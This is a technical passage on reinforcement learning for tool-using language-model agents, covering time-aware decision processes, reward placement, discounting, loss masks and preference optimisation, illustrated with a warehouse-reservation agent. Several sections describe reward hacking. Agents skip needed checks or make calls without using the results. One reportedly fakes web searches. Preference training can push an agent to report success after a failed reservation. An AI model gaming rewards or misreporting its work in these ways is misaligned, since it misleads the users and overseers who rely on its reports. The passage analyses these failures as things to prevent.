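A token-level MDP counts one step per token, whether the token is an ordinary word that may take a few hundredths of a second to generate or a closing bracket that may start an overnight job. Many simulated environments also leave out elapsed time, because they stop while the model is generating. Zheng and colleagues point out in *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) that this overstates how well slow planners would do in a changing world. They convert thinking time into simulator frames, so three seconds of thought at 20 frames per second would move the simulation forward by 60 frames.

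The clock in *Gaia2* also runs while the model generates, with striking results on tasks that have deadlines. One task is to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody has answered after three minutes. With more reasoning, GPT-5 did better on ordinary tasks and worse on timed ones:

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Tasks that need many actions | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
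| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock during generation, the high-effort score on timed tasks rose from 0.0% to 34.4%. If the clock keeps running, a reasoning token can cause the agent to fail even though it changes nothing outside the context.

A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) gives each step a duration $d$. The transition becomes $P(s', d \mid s, a)$, the joint probability of the next state and the time it takes to get there. If $R$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma$ the discount per unit of time, the value of an action is

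$$Q(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma^{d}\, V(s')\big]$$

The process is semi-Markov because the state is sufficient at the moments of decision but not necessarily between them. While a call is running, the time it has taken so far may help predict when it will finish. The same definition covers a subagent's whole run as one long step. Froger and colleagues compare requests to subagents to "options", the reinforcement-learning term for actions that extend over several steps.

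Durations also affect what the agent should do. Suppose the last stock check showed exactly five units of item 7, and other customers order one unit at random moments, on average once every 20 minutes. After $d$ minutes, the probability that someone has taken a unit is

$$b = 1 - e^{-d/20}$$

This is 0.10 after two minutes and 0.63 after 20. With the rewards from the earlier example, where a wrong reservation has a reward of −4, reserving without a new check is worth $1 - 5b$, which is 0.52 after two minutes and −2.16 after 20. A new check is worth 0.95, so it is the better choice after 12 seconds. But the context still contains the same `5`, and the model has no information about that figure's age unless the harness adds the time.

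Agents can also learn how long to wait. In *Learning to Wait* (2025), agents use the type of command and earlier delays to estimate when a result will be ready, and check back then. The delays were simulated, so it is uncertain how well this approach would work on a real computing cluster.

If $\gamma$ is 1, as is common for language models, a slow success earns the same return as a fast one. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* therefore adds a separate reward for speed:

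$$r^{\text{speed}} = h\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{completion}}}{T_{\text{baseline}}}\right)$$

$T_{\text{completion}}$ is the real time the rollout took, $T_{\text{baseline}}$ is a reference time, and $h$ falls as the ratio rises. The trainer multiplies this reward by a coefficient $\beta$ and adds it to the rewards for the result and for good intermediate behaviour. The reward is meant to encourage parallel work. If an agent needs the stock levels of three items and each call takes four seconds, it waits 12 seconds when it makes the calls one after another and four seconds when it makes them all at once.

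The same reward can encourage an agent to skip a necessary step. Suppose $h(x) = 1/(1+x)$, the reference time is eight seconds and each warehouse call takes four. An agent that checks the stock and then reserves gets a speed reward of 0.50, while one that reserves at once gets 0.67. If fewer than five units are free in 5% of runs, skipping the check lowers the average reward for the result by 0.05. Skipping therefore gives a higher average total reward when $\beta$ is above about 0.3. An SMDP that includes the other customers' orders would model how a delay changes the stock, whereas the speed reward treats all saved time as equally valuable.

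## Where the reward is placed and how it is discounted

The warehouse verifier returns a single number for a whole rollout, but the reward function $R(s, a)$ of a token-level MDP assigns a reward to every token, even if most of them are 0. Whoever sets up the training has to decide which token receives the verifier's 1 and how much of it counts towards the return of earlier tokens.

### Four places for a reward

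The simplest choice is to place the reward on the last token of the rollout. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, rewards only the final token the agent generates. Trainers that score each turn separately usually put the score on the turn's last token, as *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does. If the turn ends with a tool call, that token completes the call.

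Another option is a small penalty on every token for drifting from a reference model, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues write the combined reward as

$$R(s, a, s') = R_{\text{end}}(s, a, s') - \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\big)$$

$R_{\text{end}}$ is 0 except at the end of the text. $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between `stock(` and `reserve(` after the result `8`, and the trained policy splits it 20 to 80. The divergence is 0.19, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.019. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model but gives no information about how to do the task better.

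A trainer can also penalise particular calls, as in *AGILE*, where the agent receives a fixed penalty for asking the expert. The table applies each choice to the successful 19-token warehouse run, with invented amounts. The last three columns give the sum of the rewards from a given token onwards. A basic policy-gradient method credits the token with this sum because a token cannot affect earlier rewards.

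| Placement | Rewards | Credit at step 1, `stock(` | Credit at step 7, `2` | Credit at step 12, in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the rollout | 1 at step 19 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| End of the reservation call | 1 at step 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| End, plus a penalty on every token | 1 at step 19, −0.01 at every step | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| End, plus a charge for stock checks | 1 at step 19, −0.05 at step 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

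Moving the reward from step 8 to step 19 leaves the run's return at 1 but raises the final answer's credit from 0 to 1. The verifier checks only the database and its log, so with the reward at the end, training would reinforce the wording of the answer even if the answer gave the wrong quantity.

An exact value function would remove this difference. If nothing the agent writes after step 8 can change the outcome, the state's value is already 1 when the answer begins, and subtracting that value gives the answer's tokens an advantage of 0. Real baselines are less accurate, and GRPO uses the same baseline for the whole rollout, so the placement of the reward matters in practice.

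The verifier must also be able to check the conditions for a reward at the step where it is given. At step 8 it can check that at least five units were free, but not whether the agent will later make a second reservation. A trainer that gives the reward of 1 at step 8 therefore needs a way to revoke it.

### What a discount per token does

So far the discount factor $\gamma$ has been 1. If it is lower, the distance between a token and the reward matters, and that distance depends on what counts as a step.

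| Discount | Position | Share of the reward that counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 per token | First token of a 100-token call, reward on the last | $0.99^{99} = 0.37$ |
| 0.99 per token | First token of a 5,000-token rollout, reward on the last | $0.99^{4999} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-22}$ |
| 0.99 per call | First of 21 calls, reward on the last | $0.99^{20} = 0.82$ |

The second and third rows could describe the same rollout. The reward has practically no effect on how the rollout begins if it is discounted per token, but most of it remains if it is discounted per call.

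A discount per token also changes which behaviour is best. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time if it acts at once and 90% of the time if it first writes 200 tokens of reasoning. With a discount of 0.99 per token, the reasoning multiplies the value of success by $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. Ignoring the tokens that both versions share, the expected return is 0.12 with the reasoning and 0.60 without it, so training would favour acting at once even though it succeeds less often.

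The usual choice of $\gamma = 1$ avoids the problem. Yang and colleagues suggest that a lower value could be a simple way to keep outputs short, but note that few researchers have tried it.

### The gap between token and action discounting

Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, worked out how far the two kinds of discounting diverge. Let an action $a$ consist of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and earn the reward $R(o, a)$ when it is complete, where $o$ is the agent's observation. At the level of whole actions, the best achievable value satisfies

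$$Q(o, a) = R(o, a) + \gamma_a \max_{a'} Q(o', a')$$

Here $o'$ is the next observation, $a'$ the next action and $\gamma_a$ the discount between actions. The obvious token-level version applies a discount $\gamma_w$ after every token inside an action as well:

$$Q(o, w_{1:j-1}, w_j) = \begin{cases} \gamma_w \max_{w_{j+1}} Q(o, w_{1:j}, w_{j+1}) & \text{if } j < n \\ R(o, a) + \gamma_a \max_{w'_1} Q(o', w'_1) & \text{if } j = n \end{cases}$$

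From token $j$, the first line applies $n - j$ times before the action is complete. The second line then leads to the first token of the next action. If that action has $m$ tokens, another $m - 1$ discounts follow before it is complete. Putting these together gives

$$Q(o, w_{1:j-1}, w_j) = \gamma_w^{\,n-j}\Big[R(o, a) + \gamma_a\, \gamma_w^{\,m-1} \max_{a'} Q(o', a')\Big]$$

Subtracting this from the action-level value leaves the discrepancy:

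$$(1 - \gamma_w^{\,n-j})\, R(o, a) + \gamma_a\, (1 - \gamma_w^{\,n+m-j-1}) \max_{a'} Q(o', a')$$

The formula is exact if the run ends with the next action. In a longer run, later actions add further discounts. The discrepancy is zero when $\gamma_w = 1$ and otherwise grows with the number of tokens.

In the warehouse example, the agent emits the token `reserve(` at step 4 and receives a reward of 1 at the end of the run. The per-action and per-token discounts are both 0.99. The call has five tokens and the final answer has eleven, including the end token. Discounting by action gives `reserve(` a value of 0.99, because only one action follows. Discounting by token gives it a value of $0.99^{15} = 0.86$, because 15 tokens follow. If the harness required the 15-token JSON form of the call, the token-level value would drop to 0.78, although the reservation would be the same.

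### No discount inside an action

The repair is to set $\gamma_w$ to 1 and keep the discount between actions. Wen and colleagues call the result the Bellman backup with Action Decomposition. (A Bellman backup is a rule that updates the estimated value of one step from that of the next.)

$$Q(o, w_{1:j-1}, w_j) \leftarrow \begin{cases} \max_{w_{j+1}} Q(o, w_{1:j}, w_{j+1}) & \text{if } j < n \\ R(o, a) + \gamma \max_{w'_1} Q(o', w'_1) & \text{if } j = n \end{cases}$$

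Applying the first line repeatedly now leaves the value unchanged, so every token of the best action has the same value as the action. The number of tokens in a call no longer affects the value.

Tokens can still receive different credit. Suppose that after `reserve(7,` the policy generates `2` with probability 0.9 and the run then succeeds 95% of the time, while any other quantity leads to failure. Without discounting, the value before this token is 0.855. The token `2` has an advantage of +0.095, and a wrong quantity has an advantage of −0.855. The closing bracket after `2` has an advantage of about 0 because its probability is already close to 1.

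Choosing one token at a time also makes the search smaller. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-token actions, but a token-level learner compares 50,000 options at each of five steps.

Zhang and colleagues make the two levels consistent in the opposite way, by keeping the discount per token and giving a turn of $I$ tokens the discount $\gamma^I$. One value function can then serve both levels. In effect, this is a semi-Markov process in which time is measured in tokens. At 0.99 per token, a 100-token turn has a discount of 0.37, so the reward fades as quickly as before. *VETTA* (2026) instead uses independent discount factors for turns and tokens.

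Wen and colleagues combined their rule with PPO to make POAD. They tested it on models from 2023, mainly LLaMA2-7B, so the scores are now of historical interest. In two simulated settings, a kitchen and a household, the agent had about ten possible actions at a time, each 5 to 10 tokens long. In a third setting, it wrote data-science code in actions of up to 128 tokens. POAD did better than the version with a discount of 0.95 after every token, and the gap was larger and more consistent for code. This fits the arithmetic of the discount, under which the first token of a ten-token action receives 63% of the reward but the first token of a 128-token program receives only 0.15%.

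Lowering $\gamma_w$ from 0.95 towards 0.5 in a household task made the results progressively worse, as the formula predicts. POAD learned faster than TWOSOME, a method that treats each action as a unit, and its final results were at least as good. But in the reported results, agents trained by all three methods succeeded every time on variants of the household task with new foods or appliances, so the differences in return came from the number of steps they took.

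*Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (Wen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) combines the same idea with a drift penalty at every token.

### The discounted return in ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an open agent model with 30 billion parameters. It divides a rollout into chunks, each of which usually ends in a tool call, and discounts between chunks. The return of chunk $k$ is

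$$G_k = \gamma^{\Delta} R_{\text{final}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of chunks from this one to the end. Every token in a chunk has the same return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the warehouse run's stock check, reservation and answer have returns of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.

The ROME paper argues for a discount because early chunks in a long run are a noisy source of information. Many things happen between an early call and the final result, so giving the early call less weight reduces the noise it contributes. The paper compares its chunk-level method with a baseline on a small part of the training data. Its curves show that, with the chunk-level method, the size of the updates fluctuated less during training and the agent succeeded more often on both training and validation tasks. The method also changed how the trainer corrects for outdated samples and which tokens it leaves out, so the comparison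 does not isolate the effect of the discount.

This weighting can assign credit to the wrong choices. Elsewhere in the same report, the developers found that success on long tasks often depends on a few decisive choices, which can come early. The discount lowers the credit for an early choice whether or not it was decisive. In a failed run with a negative reward, it also puts most of the blame on the last chunks, even if the agent made its mistake at the beginning.

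### Whether to discount between calls at all

Discounting between calls reduces the value of a reward with each additional call the agent makes before earning it. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, show the benefit with a game in which an agent guesses a number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether the answer is higher or lower. With lower discount factors, the trained agent needed fewer turns and approached the optimum of about 5.6 turns, which requires halving the range with each guess. They point out that developers who use GRPO without a discount often limit the number of turns instead. In POAD's household task, a discount factor of 0.95 between actions also worked much better than no discounting.

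*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve several simulated apps. Models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters all did better when trained without a discount between turns. The discount made runs shorter, so the agents failed more of the hard tasks.

The results are compatible if the value of an extra turn differs between the tasks. In the guessing game, a wasted guess has no benefit, but a hard AppWorld task may need many turns. Suppose a careful agent succeeds 90% of the time in 30 turns, while a hasty one succeeds 50% of the time in 10. A discount factor of 0.95 per turn favours the hasty agent, whose return from the first turn is 0.32, compared with 0.20 for the careful one.

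Discounting can also make the agent skip the stock check in the warehouse run. Suppose three or four units are free in 5% of runs and at least five in the rest. An agent that always checks is always right, and takes three actions when it reserves and two when it does not. An agent that reserves at once takes two actions and fails in 5% of runs. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per action, the expected returns are 0.81 with the check and 0.86 without it. The check increases the expected return only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.95. A reward for fast completion can have the same effect, but the developer can then see the weight on speed as a separate term.

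### Spreading a fixed reward over the run

A single reward at the end of a long run gives little guidance about which parts of the run mattered. One response is to divide the reward among the tokens. Chan and colleagues did this in 2024 for models trained on human preferences, where a second language model, the reward model, scores each finished text. The reward model's attention weights determine how strongly each token influences its internal summary of the text, and the method gives each generated token a share of the score in proportion to its weight. This needs almost no extra computation because the reward model already calculates the weights.

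If the reward model placed 40% of its attention on the `2` in `reserve(7, 2)`, that token would receive 0.4 of a total reward of 1. Chan and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward this way does not change which policy is best. Without a discount, this is because every complete text still has the same total reward, up to a constant factor. The method made training faster and more stable in their tests. But the attention weights reflect what influenced the score, which may differ from what caused the task to succeed.

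*How Much, Then Where* (2026) first estimates the credit for a whole action, then divides it among the action's tokens. The weights used for this average one, so the division cannot inflate the action's credit. Shuffling the weights among the tokens lowered scores on three tests by 1.7, 1.7 and 3.3 points, so which tokens received more weight had some effect.

### Rewarding progress the verifier can check

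For tool-using agents, the environment itself can often show which turn mattered. Ma and colleagues rerun a task's acceptance checks after every turn during training. If $\Phi_t$ is the fraction of checks that pass after turn $t$, the reward for that turn is

$$r_t = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

with $c = 0.5$. In their example, an agent has to move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others. One attempt only reads the list of alarms, while another moves the alarm and switches off one of the others. Both fail, so an outcome reward gives both 0. The progress reward gives the second attempt 0.17 for each of its two useful turns.

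The progress rewards of a run add up to $c$ times the difference between its final and initial progress, whatever happened in between. An agent that made a reservation, cancelled it and made it again would lose on the cancellation what it had gained on the first reservation, so it would earn no more than if it had made the reservation once.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the placement matters. One version added the final progress to the score for the whole run, while ProCredit also credited progress to the turns in which it occurred. Both gave any complete run the same total score. The figures are the share of AppWorld tasks completed, averaged over three training runs:

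| Model size | Outcome only (GRPO) | Progress added to the total | Progress credited by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3% | 65.4% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 72.8% | 74.8% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 75.0% | 76.4% | 78.7% |

Crediting progress by turn beat the version with the same total at every size, by 6.1, 3.4 and 2.2 points. Some individual results varied by several points between training runs, so the smaller gaps are less certain. The method also needs checks that can run on an unfinished task.

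A stock check changes nothing in the database, so its progress reward is 0. With no discount, its credit still includes all later rewards, so in a successful warehouse run it would have the same credit as the reservation.

### Rewarding the form of a call

Other rewards depend on the calls themselves. *ToolSample* (2025) compares each call with a reference call and scores the format, tool name, parameter names and parameter values separately. If the model generates the JSON form of `reserve(2, 7)` instead of `reserve(7, 2)`, it gets credit for everything except the values. An outcome reward would give this call the same score as unreadable text.

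Partial credit is most useful early in training, when correct calls are rare. *Tool-R0* (2026) divides even the format score into parts, with 0.3 for marking the call, 0.3 for making it parseable and 0.4 for including a name and arguments in the standard form. But a reward that adds up the parts can give credit for matching arguments in a call to the wrong tool. If the correct call is `reserve(7, 2)` and the model generates `stock(7)`, it gets credit for the item number. *MATCH* (2026) prevents this by scoring the arguments only if the tool is correct, and gives the format score a small weight.

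Rewards that depend on the number of calls are riskier. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives a successful run 1 and a failed run −1, plus 0.1 for correct formatting and 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call. The tool-call bonus is capped at 1, so a failed run never scores higher than a successful one. But the successful warehouse run scores 1.3, and the same run with eight needless stock checks added scores 2.1. A trainer would have to reduce the bonus later to make the shorter run preferable.

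*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded agents for making the tool calls in a reference solution to a chemistry question, without penalising any others. The trained agent made 98% of the required calls, but it averaged 18.3 calls per question when 3.15 were enough. In 97% of episodes it used up its call budget without giving an answer. Adding precision, the share of calls that were needed, to the reward fixed this.

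The opposite mistake teaches an agent to avoid tools. An early reward in *S1-VL* (2026), which trains a model to work with scientific images, gave a perfect tool score to runs with no tool calls, and the model stopped using tools. The revised reward gives a bonus for using a tool, full marks for one call and fewer marks for each further call. That worked for this model, but the same rule would penalise the warehouse agent for making a reservation after checking the stock.

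*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) ties the limit to the task. It sets a budget $B$ above the number of calls in a reference solution and charges only for the excess:

$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = -\alpha \cdot \frac{\max(0,\, n_{\text{calls}} - B)}{B}$$

With 50% slack, a task that needs four calls has a budget of six calls. The warehouse task would have a budget of three, which allows a second stock check.

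An agent can make the right number of well-formed calls without using the results. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls it "tool-call hacking" when an agent satisfies the format and answers correctly but its behaviour does not depend on what the tools return. For example, a warehouse agent could call `stock(7)` and then reserve two units whatever number came back. With a format reward and the usual verifier, it would get full reward in every run with at least five free units.

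A language model that judges the agent's process can be misled in a similar way. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a reward for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, which an agent can earn by running the same test several times. It adds fixed checks for repeated commands and commands that do nothing. These checks can only lower the reward, so an agent cannot earn reward by satisfying them.

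Yang and colleagues note that every additional reward term gives the policy something new to exploit. This has also happened in a deployed product, GPT-5.1 Thinking (2025), where OpenAI lists using a calculator tool to avoid citations among the model's deceptive behaviours. A training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model learned to do arithmetic in the browser while behaving as if it had searched.

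## Training on tokens: the gradient, the mask and credit between tokens

Once a run has a reward, the trainer uses it to update the language model's parameters. This doesn't require knowing how the tools work, because the token-level decision process separates the probabilities that training can change from those it cannot.

### Why the tools drop out of the gradient

As in the token-by-token warehouse run, the probability of a complete run $\tau$ is

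$$p_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t) \; \prod_j P(o_j \mid \text{call}_j, \text{world})$$

The expected return is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, a sum over every possible run, which nobody can compute. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, and this turns the gradient into an average over runs that the trainer can sample:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

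The logarithm also turns the products into sums:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t) + \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla_\theta \log P(o_j \mid \text{call}_j, \text{world})}_{=\,0}$$

The second sum is zero because the warehouse's responses do not depend on the model's parameters. The remaining term is the policy gradient, with the run's reward in place of the advantage. Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same amount.

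With the probabilities from that run, the logarithm is −0.384 for the tokens plus −0.051 for the tool results. Only the token term depends on the policy's parameters, so the tool term drops out of the gradient and the trainer does not have to compute it. The tools still determine which runs occur and the reward each run receives, so the trainer has to be able to run them, but it needs no model of them. This also holds when other customers' orders are hidden, because the policy's token probabilities depend only on the context.

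The derivation fails if a tool's output depends on the parameters being trained, as when the tool is a subagent that uses the same model, unless the trainer treats the subagent's tokens as actions.

### The loss mask

Training software usually processes a rollout as one long sequence and computes a loss for every token in it. The tool results are in that sequence, although the derivation gives them no gradient. The trainer therefore needs a loss mask, which is 1 for tokens the model sampled and 0 for all others. For the warehouse run, it looks like this:

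| Tokens | Source | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| $C_0$, the tool descriptions and instruction | Harness | 0 |
| `stock(` `7` `)` | Model | 1 1 1 |
| `8` | Warehouse | 0 |
| `reserve(` `7` `,` `2` `)` | Model | 1 1 1 1 1 |
| `reserved` `2` | Warehouse | 0 0 |
| The final answer and end token | Model | 1, eleven times |

The token `2` appears once with a mask of 1 and once with a mask of 0, because the mask depends only on a token's source. Masked tokens stay in the context, so the probability of `reserve(` still depends on the `8` before it.

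Without the mask, a successful run would raise the model's probability of generating `8` after `stock(7)`. This cannot make the agent more successful, because the number always comes from the database. But the model uses the same parameters to predict stock figures and to choose calls, so the extra updates can disturb its choices. They also train it to write plausible results itself.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, measured the effect on models that answer questions with a search engine. The model writes a query between two markers, and the software inserts three passages from Wikipedia. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one. With $I(y_t)$ as the mask and $\rho_t$ as the token's new probability divided by its old one, the PPO objective for a run is

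$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_t I(y_t)\, \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The average includes only the model's own tokens, so a long passage does not dilute their weight. The GRPO version also applies the mask to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Otherwise the trainer would penalise changes in how the model predicts Wikipedia text.

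The table gives the share of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly after training with PPO:

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the mask | 48.0% | 43.3% | 19.6% | 43.1% |
| Without the mask | 38.8% | 32.5% | 10.8% | 34.3% |

The mask helped on all seven datasets. Even without it, the trained model beat the 30.4% average of an untrained model that received search results for the original question. So the errors from unmasked text slow or limit learning here but don't prevent it. The mask alone is not enough to keep training stable, since GRPO runs with the mask eventually collapsed, while PPO runs did not.

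Other search agents use the same rule, and *R1-Searcher* (2025) gives the same reason, that the model is not supposed to generate the documents. *MaskSearch* (2025) also masks retrieved text during supervised training on example runs. This training uses no reward, but an unmasked loss would still teach the model to imitate the search engine.

In *R-Search* (2025), the model reads retrieved documents and then writes out the evidence it selects as relevant. The documents have a mask of 0 and the evidence a mask of 1, even where it repeats a document's words, because the model selects the evidence and can learn to select it better.

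When the *Search-R1* model produces neither a valid query nor an answer, the software adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." to the run. Jin and colleagues define the mask only for generated and retrieved tokens, which leaves out this text. It reads like the model's own reasoning, but the policy did not sample it, so under the derivation it should have a mask of 0.

### Small choices with exact probabilities

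Computing the policy gradient requires the probability of each action. If a model scored each possible five-token call as a unit, turning one score into a probability would require summing $|V|^5$ scores, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. A language model needs only $|V|$ scores for each of the five tokens, and multiplying the five token probabilities gives the exact probability of the call.

The two views give the same gradient if every token in the call has the same advantage, because

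$$A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{call}) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_i \mid c_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the call's $i$-th token and $c_i$ the context before it. Splitting the call into tokens thus makes the calculation feasible, but it improves the assignment of credit only if the trainer gives different tokens different advantages.

Tokens with equal advantages can still receive different updates, because the derivative of $\log p_i$ with respect to the chosen token's score is $1 - p_i$ at temperature 1. The gradient on that score is the advantage times this derivative. In the earlier group of four rollouts, each success had an advantage of +0.58 and the failure had −1.73. Suppose that, in a successful run, the model generated the quantity `2` with probability 0.9 and the closing bracket with probability 0.999. The gradient is then 0.058 for the `2` and 0.00058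 for the bracket. If the failed run contained the quantity `3`, generated with probability 0.05, the gradient on its score is −1.64.

The updates therefore concentrate on tokens where the model could easily have generated something else. These include the wrong quantity, but also harmless variations in wording in the final answer. The updates to the wording cancel out only on average, over many rollouts.

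### Learning from pairs of runs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model or new rollouts. It assumes that the probability of preferring output $w$ to output $l$ depends on the difference in their total rewards:

$$P(w \succ l) = \sigma\big(R(w) - R(l)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

DPO's original derivation treated the whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the method again for the token-level MDP of plain text. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy when the trainer charges a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and let $V^*$ be the value of a state under $\pi^*$, including future penalties. Then for each token $a$ that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$,

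$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s, a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The left-hand side is the scaled log-probability ratio, which the trainer can compute. The right-hand side is the token's reward plus the change in value. Along a response the changes cancel: each state's value appears once with a plus sign, when a token leads to it, and once with a minus sign, when the next token leaves it. The final state has value 0, so only the value of the prompt remains:

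$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so subtracting one total from the other removes $V^*(s_0)$ as well. The trainer can then fit the preferences with log-probability ratios alone.

The ratios also give each token a share of the credit, although people compared only whole responses. To illustrate this, Rafailov and colleagues inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a summary of a post about a job interview. The ratios of a trained model identified the tokens of both errors. This single hand-picked example, from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, shows that such credit is possible but not how reliable it is.

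They suggest that DPO on full runs could also teach web-browsing agents how to explore. Their proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that each token leads to exactly one next state.

### What a random tool result leaves over

If a token triggers a tool, its log-probability ratio reflects the average value over all the results the tool might return, because the model chooses the token before it has the result. The run then continues from the value of the result it actually received. These two values no longer cancel, and the total reward of a run becomes

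$$\sum_t r_t = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \sum_{\text{calls}} \Big(V^*(s') - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big]\Big)$$

Xiong, Shi and colleagues derive this formula with whole turns as actions in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024). The last sum compares each result's value with the value expected before the call. Pan and Schölkopf find the same term for the returns of any MDP in *Skill or Luck?* (2024) and call it luck. They treat the environment as a second player, nature, whose moves have their own advantages.

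The warehouse shows how a return divides up. Assume that the agent always checks the stock, that the shelf is equally likely to hold eight units or four, and that the current policy then succeeds 80% or 40% of the time. As in the earlier example, `reserve(7, 2)` has an action value of 0.95 after the result `8`. Assume also that it fails only when another customer gets there first. Without a drift penalty, a successful run with eight units divides as follows:

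| Part of the return | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected return at the start | 0.60 |
| Luck: the shelf holds eight units, not four | +0.20 |
| Skill: the agent makes the correct reservation | +0.15 |
| Luck: no other customer gets there first | +0.05 |
| Return | 1.00 |

If another customer does get there first, the last piece of luck is −0.95 and the return is 0.

A preference trainer that ignores luck can change the wrong probabilities. Suppose two runs are identical up to the reservation. In one, the reservation succeeds and the agent reports this. In the other, the warehouse returns an error and the agent honestly reports that the reservation failed. The successful run is preferred. The tokens up to the reservation have the same ratios in both runs and cancel, so the trainer can fit this preference only by making the report of success more likely or the honest report of failure less likely.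 But nothing the agent writes after the error can change the reward, so the best policy would keep the reference model's probabilities there.

Policy-gradient training also gives the honest report a low reward. However, every other report sampled after the same error gets the same low reward, so the changes to the reports' probabilities cancel on average. Luck makes the updates noisier without changing their average direction.

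The environment's probabilities cancel in DPO, just as they vanish from the policy gradient, which makes this problem easy to miss. Dividing a run's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference model removes every factor $P(o_j \mid \dots)$. Xiong and colleagues point out that this gives a simple loss for agents, but not always one that leads to the best policy. It can miss the best policy because the tool results also cause differences in value, which do not cancel.

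In the paper's own experiments, the tool runs programs written to solve maths problems. Such a program usually has only one possible output, so the luck term is zero and the simple loss is correct. Training with this loss and the tool output masked raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. For tools with random results, the paper proposes training a value function to estimate the luck term and subtracting it, though this would give up much of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

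Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the objective instead. The usual penalty compares the two policies' choices in each state. Theirs compares $d^\pi(s, a)$, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each pair of state and action. The best frequencies then have the form

$$d^*(s, a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\text{ref}}(s, a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

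where $Z$ is the same constant for every pair. It still appears once per step, so it would not cancel between runs of different lengths, and Shi and colleagues normalise for length to remove it. The resulting loss, DMPO, is a weighted version of DPO. In a run of $T$ turns, turn $t$ (counting from 0) has the weight

$$\phi(t, T) = \gamma^t\, \frac{1 - \gamma^{T-t}}{1 - \gamma^T}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the warehouse run's stock check, reservation and answer have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.30.

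This does not remove luck, because the formula for $d^*$ makes high-reward states more frequent, including states that differ only in what a tool returned. In the warehouse, confirmations outnumber errors 19 to 1 after a correct reservation. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward of 1 for an answer after a confirmation, the formula gives a ratio of about 52 to 1. No policy can achieve that, because the actual ratio depends on the other customers.

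Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the best frequencies may be unattainable, and say that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in changing environments with several turns. The second claim is too strong in general, because the policy gradient follows the true expected return as long as the agent can make new rollouts, but it is a fair warning about losses that use only a fixed set of pairs.

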